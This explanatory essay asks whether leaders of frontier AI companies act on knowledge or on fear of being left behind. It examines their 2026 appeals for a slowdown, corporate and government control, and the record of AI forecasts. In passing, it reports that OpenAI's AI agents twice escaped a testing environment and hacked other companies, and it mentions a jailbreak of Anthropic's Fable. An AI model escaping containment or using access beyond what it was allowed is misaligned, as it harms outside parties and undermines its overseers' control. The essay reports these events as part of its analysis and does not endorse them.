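# Whether AI's leaders act on knowledge or on fear of being left behind

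## The two accounts and the decisions they try to explain

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a small group of executives, investors and officials decides how fast they do it. Observers explain this group's decisions in two ways. In the informed-leaders account, its members understand where the technology is heading and steer it deliberately. In the fear account, they build the technology as fast as they can because they expect a rival to build it first if they don't.

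Both accounts try to explain why, in late 2026, the heads of competing AI companies asked governments to slow them down but kept building. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes three of these appeals, all from 30 November. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the US government to have the power to block the training or release of a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Amodei had first appealed eleven weeks earlier, but no law had followed and the models had kept getting stronger.

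This behaviour seems odd, because people who believe their product could escape human control can stop making it, and those who don't believe this have little reason to invite inspectors in.

### Terms and deciders

The best-known frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Training takes enormous data centres. The few companies that own the largest cloud data centres are called hyperscalers. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and two companies that also train frontier models, Google and Meta. These four planned a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips.

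Many of these companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the full range of mental work. The meaning of the term varies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the term to 1997 and points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it in purely financial terms, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. "Superintelligence" usually means a system well beyond AGI and far more capable than any person.

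The leaders worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does more of the work of building the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this had begun across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains the concern in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Once models are more capable than the people who design them, he says, those people can no longer impose their will on them. If he is right, the people now directing AI development may not be able to do so for long.

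Founders and chief executives have the most visible role, since they choose what to train and when to release it. Their boards can overrule or dismiss them. Hyperscalers decide whether to supply the computing power, and investors decide whether to pay for it. Investors have a lot at stake, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Governments can subsidise the industry, restrict it or leave it alone. The Trump administration mostly left it alone until April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find long-hidden security flaws in widely used software. After that, the administration became a gatekeeper for the industry, according to the same Axios article.

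These people do not all share one view. In September, Amodei told a conference in San Francisco that AI development should slow down, while the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, argued the opposite. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), citing the Guardian, quotes him as saying "Run as fast as you can." According to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, Altman, who runs one of the leading AI companies, is uneasy about how few of them there are.

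### The informed-leaders account

The case that AI's leaders act on knowledge begins with their early access to the models. Staff at a frontier AI company use a model months before the public does, run the tests, and are the first to hear when something goes wrong. Several leaders were also thinking about the dangers long before they had products to sell. Amodei, for example, was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed.

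*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest statement of the account by someone inside the industry. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on developers' choices, rather than being fixed: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company near the front can therefore lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own, through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice.

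Altman and Brockman reason similarly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They give one belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control, as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

The AI Now Institute gives a hostile version of the same account. It argues that talk of AGI as imminent and inevitable keeps investment flowing to the few firms that already control the data and computing power, and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. On this reading too, the leaders know what they are doing, but they do it for their own benefit.

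### The fear account

One can hold the fear account without thinking the leaders foolish, because it depends on what each of them believes about the others. Musk once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he later started an AI company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his explanation from June 2025 that AI was coming whether he worked on it or not, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant". Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a "collective fatalism" of this kind across the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it.

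The best testimony comes from people inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the request had support from leaders as well as staff. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed together but whoever slows alone risks losing.

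The November appeals make sense if AI's leaders fear being left behind. Leaders with that fear would want a rule that binds everyone, and would keep competing until they got one.

### Two questions

Both accounts can explain the same appeals because they mostly answer different questions. One is whether the leaders understand the consequences of what they are building, and the other is whether they are free to act on that understanding. A leader is free in this sense if they could slow down without expecting a rival to take whatever they gave up. Both understanding and freedom come in degrees.

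A survey of ordinary companies suggests that fear of being left behind can grow even as executives feel better informed about AI, and so is more than a symptom of ignorance. Davison (2026), in *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on*, reported the second yearly survey of 2,500 chief executives by Cisco, which makes network equipment. The share who said that their grasp of AI held them back in the boardroom fell from 75% to 57% in a year, while the share who worried that they were underinvesting in AI rose from 57% to 67%. The exact figures deserve some suspicion, because the executives were judging their own understanding and Cisco benefits if they buy more equipment.

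Crossing the two questions gives four possibilities.

| | Free to slow down | Under pressure not to |
|---|---|---|
| **Understand the consequences** | *Planners*: they have weighed the outcome and are building towards it | *Trapped*: they see the danger and keep going, because stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival |
| **Do not understand them** | *Confident*: they wrongly think they have the matter in hand | *Frightened*: they build or buy because others do, without knowing what it will bring |

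Amodei's essays describe Anthropic as acting largely on a plan, and the AI Now Institute describes the whole industry that way, but more critically. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, sees even the appeals for a slowdown as a plan. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they should restrain. His reason was that large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't.

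*Pacing the Frontier* describes AI's leaders as trapped by rivalry. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the employees behind it, added in a comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Money can trap them too. Quartz noted that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, used the word "trap" for the trillions of dollars at stake in AI.

Two sets of critics who agree on almost nothing else describe the leaders as confident and wrong. *Making Sense of the Death Race* grants that some people race because others do, but finds this "somewhat overdoing things" as a general explanation. It mainly suspects ordinary optimism and a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. It quotes Amodei putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and compares this with the standard for bridges, where engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty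 years. Even the low end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times higher than that limit. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, by contrast, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many key innovations away from it. The past year has made that view harder to defend. Meta AI's chief scientist, in signing the employees' letter, wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

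A more modest charge of ignorance is easier to defend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) says that companies that build large language models do not know exactly why or how the models work. But a person can see clearly that a machine is dangerous to run without knowing how it works, and much of the leaders' stated alarm rests on that combination.

Fear of being left behind is clearest among companies that buy AI. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had brought the return they expected. Only 37% agreed that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so many were investing in a way they would not defend as a general rule. These findings do not necessarily apply to the companies that train the models,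 because their leaders know far more about AI than a typical buyer does and have different things to lose.

One person can also fit more than one account. In his November essay, Amodei writes as a planner when he says that the right choices can make the risks very small, but as someone under pressure when he calls a pause infeasible and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He may be right in both cases. Whether AI's leaders are planners or trapped therefore has no single answer, and it is more useful to look at particular decisions.

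### Four kinds of decision

The first decision is to found a company. A founder has no market share to defend and no shareholders to satisfy, so competition should explain this decision less than any later one, and personal belief should explain it more. Musk's remark about spectators complicates this, because some people feel left behind before they have a company to lose.

Spending on data centres is the easiest decision to measure. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers' plans for 2026 grew from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. But a company could spend the same amount out of fear or calculation, so one also has to look at what it expected to get for the money and whether it would have spent as much had its rivals spent less.

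A company's decision to release a model is evidence of both what it knows and how free it is to act on that knowledge. By the time of release, the company has tested the model and knows more about it than any outsider. If its tests find a serious problem and it releases the model anyway because a competitor has just released one, ignorance is not a good explanation for the decision.

The accounts differ most on slowing down. If leaders saw a grave danger, free ones would slow down themselves, while trapped ones would mainly ask for a rule. In 2026 the companies did some of both. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into at least two other companies. So a company can slow down alone, at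 least for a while, but it is unclear whether it could do so for long enough to matter, since a rival can close a gap of more than six weeks.

### Why the answer matters

Some of the people making these decisions believe that a mistake could be catastrophic and hard to undo, and the remedy depends on which category they fall into. Better information helps the uninformed. Independent testing can correct misplaced confidence, and a frightened buyer who learns what a technology is worth has less need to copy others. Trapped leaders gain little from another warning because they already believe the warnings, and in many cases wrote them. News that AI is more powerful than expected could even make their situation worse by raising the value of winning. They need coordination, or outside rules that also bind their rivals.

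The plan Amodei published in September divides along much the same line. A company can take one step alone, letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Limiting the pace of progress requires agreement across the industry, some forms of which need government support because of legal obstacles. The last step requires agreement between the United States and its authoritarian rivals. How much of this is necessary depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would probably not be enough. If Lifland is right, the United States would still be under pressure to compete with China even if its government freed American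 companies from competing with one another.

Planners have the facts and room to act, so they need a different remedy, one that addresses their aims and who holds them to account. Karpf (2026) takes this view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation can change what the market rewards. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But Anthropic is currently winning, and Karpf does not think the leading company should set the speed of the race.

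## What it means to control the AI industry, and who does

Karpf objects to letting the leading company set the speed of the race, and so assumes that it could. Whether it could depends on what control means, because people with great power over one AI project may have very little over the others.

A person or organisation controls an outcome if their decision settles it, even when others object. Influence is weaker and only changes the odds. Authority is a right to decide, which other people may or may not respect. Control comes in degrees, depending on how much someone must give up to use it. A chief executive who could stop a project only by bankrupting the company has less control over it than one who could stop it and keep the company running.

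Control over AI consists of three powers. The power to start a project requires money, computing power and people who know how to train a model. The power to stop one's own project requires authority inside the company, and enough loyalty from staff and backers that they don't continue the work elsewhere. The power to stop everyone's project requires a way to bind rivals, including those in other countries.

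Anthropic's leaders have shown that they can start an AI project and, at least briefly, delay it, but they had no power to stop everyone else's. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to form the company, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023). When Anthropic delayed its next model in 2026, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies did not have to wait.

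AI development continues as long as one capable company continues, so no company can end it alone. Suppose six companies decide independently whether to stop, and each is 50% likely to stop. The chance that all six stop is 1 in 64. Even if each were 90% likely to stop, the chance would be only 53%. If one group decided for all six, the chance would be 50% in the first case and 90% in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether the leaders decide together, and not only how few of them there are.

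### The elite view

The idea that a few people inevitably end up in charge is much older than AI. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, which should have resisted rule by a few better than most organisations, and found that a few ruled there too. Under what he called the iron law of oligarchy, a large organisation needs full-time leaders, who gain expertise and control over information until the members depend on them. This explains how leaders come to dominate their own organisation, but not why the leaders of different organisations would act together.

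In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch made the decisions that mattered most to the United States. In his view, they had similar backgrounds, moved between the top jobs in business, the military and government, and often had the same interests, so they did not need to conspire.

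The political scientist Robert Dahl replied in 1958 that great resources give a group only the potential for control. To show that an elite rules, he argued, researchers have to find important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups and check whether it regularly got its way. Dahl also pointed out that a divided group can lose to a united one with fewer resources.

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute makes a modern version of the elite argument. Around 2012, it became clear that existing algorithms improved a great deal with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had plenty of both, and they quickly hired people who could use them. On this view, the belief that bigger models are better also protects the companies that can afford them. By 2025, AI Now listed only six key players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft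 backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

The companies also have power over what researchers work on. Myers West argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that the companies increasingly define the career incentives in AI research, the measures of prestige at leading conferences and what counts as the leading edge. If so, a researcher who wants to develop a different kind of AI may struggle to get noticed, even if nobody forbids the work.

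The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), compares the leading companies to colonial empires. Hao argues that they take other people's writing, art and personal data as raw material, and rely on poorly paid workers, such as the Kenyans who sorted disturbing text for OpenAI. They also employ or fund many of the people who study AI, which affects what the public learns about it. They justify all this by citing a mission to benefit humanity and the threat that a worse empire might get there first. In Hao's account, this fear of a rival helps keep the companies powerful.

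The argument for control by an elite can be set out like this:

1. Training the most capable AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and expertise.
2. A few companies hold most of these resources.
3. Their position lets them shape research and policy, which makes alternatives harder to develop.
4. A few people make the main decisions inside each company.
5. These people act together, either by agreement or because they want the same things.
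6. A small group therefore controls the direction and pace of AI.

There is good evidence that frontier AI takes enormous resources. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. "It's the difference between an ant and a cat," he answered, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

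Those resources have also remained concentrated, although AI Now considered the industry a bubble and its power vastly inflated. In 2025, AI Now contrasted Anthropic's heavy losses with its $61.5 billion valuation. In May 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion. A high valuation can't disprove a bubble, but the companies on the list have not yet lost their position. The list leaves out China, though. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead but also counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers. No single government therefore has authority over all of the few companies that matter.

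### Founders and their votes

At several of these companies, one or two people can outvote all the other shareholders because they hold a special class of share that carries extra votes.

At Alphabet, which owns Google, each Class B share has ten votes and each ordinary Class A share has one. After a share sale in June 2026, Class B shares carried 58.83% of the votes, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder resolution on the website of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment.

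Musk has even more control over SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI. He had 85.1% of the votes before it sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company puts his share after the sale at more than 82%, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). He has less control over Tesla, where he has complained in the past of not having enough say, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*.

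These votes matter to the fear account because a founder with a majority can't claim that shareholders would remove them for slowing down. Zuckerberg could stop training frontier models and keep his job. He would still feel some pressure from investors, since a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid in stock. Alphabet, for example, sold its new shares partly to pay for AI infrastructure. But if founders like these can't slow down, it is more because of rivals and staff than because of shareholder votes.

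### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's founders tried to keep shareholders from having any control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Hetzner describes how investors had to accept that OpenAI's charter took priority over their financial stake. The board therefore had the authority to stop almost anything the company did.

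On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as a director without warning Microsoft, the company's largest investor. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had tried to hire both men, partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk. He also promised a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match their pay.

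OpenAI's employees had money at stake too. They were in the middle of selling shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. Many signed a petition against the board's decision to remove him. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman and now regretted it, also signed.

Altman returned within days. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined Adam D'Angelo, who stayed. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. The jury in the Musk trial saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors.

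OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman but not enough control over the company to make the decision last. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted within their discretion but had not expected to destabilise the company. Employees and Microsoft overturned the decision together, and neither could easily have done it alone. Microsoft offered the employees one of the few places where they could continue the same work as a team. Without them, Microsoft would have kept a stake in OpenAI's technology but lost many of the people most able to improve it.

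If the directors had refused to back down, Altman and much of the staff would probably have continued their work at Microsoft. The board could have wrecked OpenAI without stopping the research, because competition for staff had weakened its power to stop even its own project.

The board also depended for information on the executive it was supervising, which put it in a weak position, as Michels would have recognised. In 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

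WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust in him, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so there is reason to be careful about treating the crisis as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. The finding also calls for caution, because the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Still, if the directors who fired Altman had publicly cited a specific danger, more of the staff might have sided with them.

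### The US government and Anthropic in June 2026

The US government had much more success in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 for general use, with extra safeguards around its hacking abilities. Anthropic had already resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

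At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and revealed abilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the government placed no such controls on GPT-5.5.

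The legal basis for the order was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce used a confidential letter that tells one company it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because a person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Another company sued over the order on 23 June.

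Anthropic complied on the day the order arrived, long before any court could settle these questions. The Commerce Department won with uncertain authority, unlike OpenAI's directors, who had clear authority and lost. Anthropic had good reasons not to defy the government. It relied on federal contracts, and an open fight could have disrupted the public share sale it was preparing. It was also already in court with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

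In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide by the next day. In return for better relations, Anthropic offered the government access to future models before release, so officials could test them for weaknesses.

Other companies noticed. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". By 8 July, the government had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress article calls the result a licensing system in all but name, though President Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any such system. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models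 it covered.

The US government can stop a release by an American company, and could probably stop all of them for a time. In June it did much less. It did not order Anthropic to stop training new models, and it left the company's less powerful ones alone. It also had no comparable power over Chinese companies. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Anyone who accepts that argument will hesitate to use the government's power.

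### Whether the few decide together

In both cases, the supposed members of an AI elite fought one another. OpenAI's directors lost to their own staff and largest investor, and Nadella acted partly to keep Altman away from Google and Musk. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best product off the market. These cases are poor evidence for a united elite by Dahl's test, because no one group got its way in both.

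Mills might answer that members of an elite can quarrel and still belong to it. AI's leaders do have close ties. Google competes with Anthropic and backs it. Anthropic pays Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, by Axios' figures. Musk could hurt a rival by cutting off its computers, but he would lose a great deal of money. Summers ran the Treasury and later joined OpenAI's board. Five days after the order against Anthropic, Trump met Altman, Hassabis and other business leaders at a G7 gathering in France.

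Given these ties, Premise 5 is plausible about what the industry builds but weak about how fast it builds it. Companies that all expect to profit from larger general-purpose models will build them without needing an agreement. They may also cooperate when they give up little by doing so. After the June dispute, Anthropic said that it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. In 2024, Myers West had described the same pattern of companies creating their own forums and setting their own standards where global rules were missing. But sharing a goal does not help companies slow down when each wants to reach it first.

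### The reply that nobody is in charge

One could even argue that rivalry leaves nobody in control of AI. Open-weight models strengthen this argument because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, people around the world could have kept using their copies.

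Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Even companies that keep their weights secret can lose some control of what they have built. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

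However, companies and governments still have some control. Zuckerberg can decide what Meta trains, and the US government has shown that it can interrupt a release. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but few organisations can train the next one. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

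No single company or government appears able to stop every AI project. The American and Chinese governments might be able to do it together, since nearly all known frontier developers are in those two countries, but each would have to trust the other to enforce the same limits at home.

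## How much the leaders know, and how good their forecasts have been

A leader who can stop a project still has to know when to stop it. That requires knowing what current models can do, what models will be able to do in a year or two, and how AI will eventually affect society. People who know a great deal about one of these may know little about the others. For example, an engineer may know exactly how well a model writes code but have no special insight into how cheap code will affect wages.

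### What present models can do

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measurement that the company had kept private, giving outsiders a rare look at a frontier AI company's inside information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that rival companies use the measurement to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

The measurement concerns pretraining, in which a company trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The company then checks how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The loss is the average of the negative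 natural logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 (47%), began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%).

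METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken OpenAI more than three years at the old pace but would take less than six months at the new one. OpenAI's leaders could see this change as it happened through most of 2026, while almost everyone else had to wait until late November to learn of it.

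In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argued without claiming to be certain that public information largely explains the jump. Brockman had described a model from about March as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people in the field already believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years. If gw is right, a careful outsider could have guessed the direction of the change, though probably not its size.

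Knowing your own models also tells you little about a rival's. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. Before these disclosures, even the best-informed people had to guess how fast their competitors' pretraining was improving. Someone who knew their own company's models very well could easily still fear being left behind.

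The loss has limits even inside a company. Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's leaders can therefore infer from a falling loss that the next model will probably be stronger, but not exactly what it will be able to do.

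Testing the finished model answers some of these questions, but testing is getting harder too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 surprised the company. It happened during a security test and led to a hack of Hugging Face, an AI startup, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) adds that OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two models at the time. So the company misjudged its models even while testing what they could do.

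OpenAI improved its security afterwards, but agents escaped again in September. The company then paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The second escape is stronger evidence of ignorance than the first, because OpenAI already knew what kind of failure to expect and had had two months to prevent it.

On 6 September, between the two escapes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had similar worries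 about unreleased models, Axios reported in November. Pachocki knew that his company could not fully control what it was building, but OpenAI could not predict from this where its security would fail.

### What models will do in a year or two

The best recent test of short-term forecasts comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Its evidence includes a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, Todd's own predictions and a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. The panel also collected forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

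| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
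| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, even though he had expected more than most people on the panel. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who heard a leader promise something within six months, and expected it in six to 18 months, would have done pretty well.

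Superforecasters did surprisingly badly. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock became curious about expertise in the 1980s, when respected analysts disagreed completely about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then tested experts' political forecasts and found many of them poor. He later identified superforecasters, who did much better. They usually start with how often something has happened before and make small adjustments. This works well in politics, where most years resemble the last, but it can fail when a technology improves much faster than it used to.

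Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025, he did not know whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On the kind of curve that AI was following, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

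His comparison is informal, and it probably makes the leaders look more skilful than they were. The results in the table are not independent, because most depend on whether the faster trend continued. Someone who guessed right about that alone would have beaten the superforecasters on nearly every row. Company leaders also make many vague predictions, so a scorer has to decide which ones to count. Most forecasters were also right about the economic effects, which matter a great deal. They expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little.

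The record looks worse for the leaders' most famous predictions. In early 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. Two months later, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades all three as misses. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026, one had come true. But the site tracks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than the rest, so a fair sample would probably show better results.

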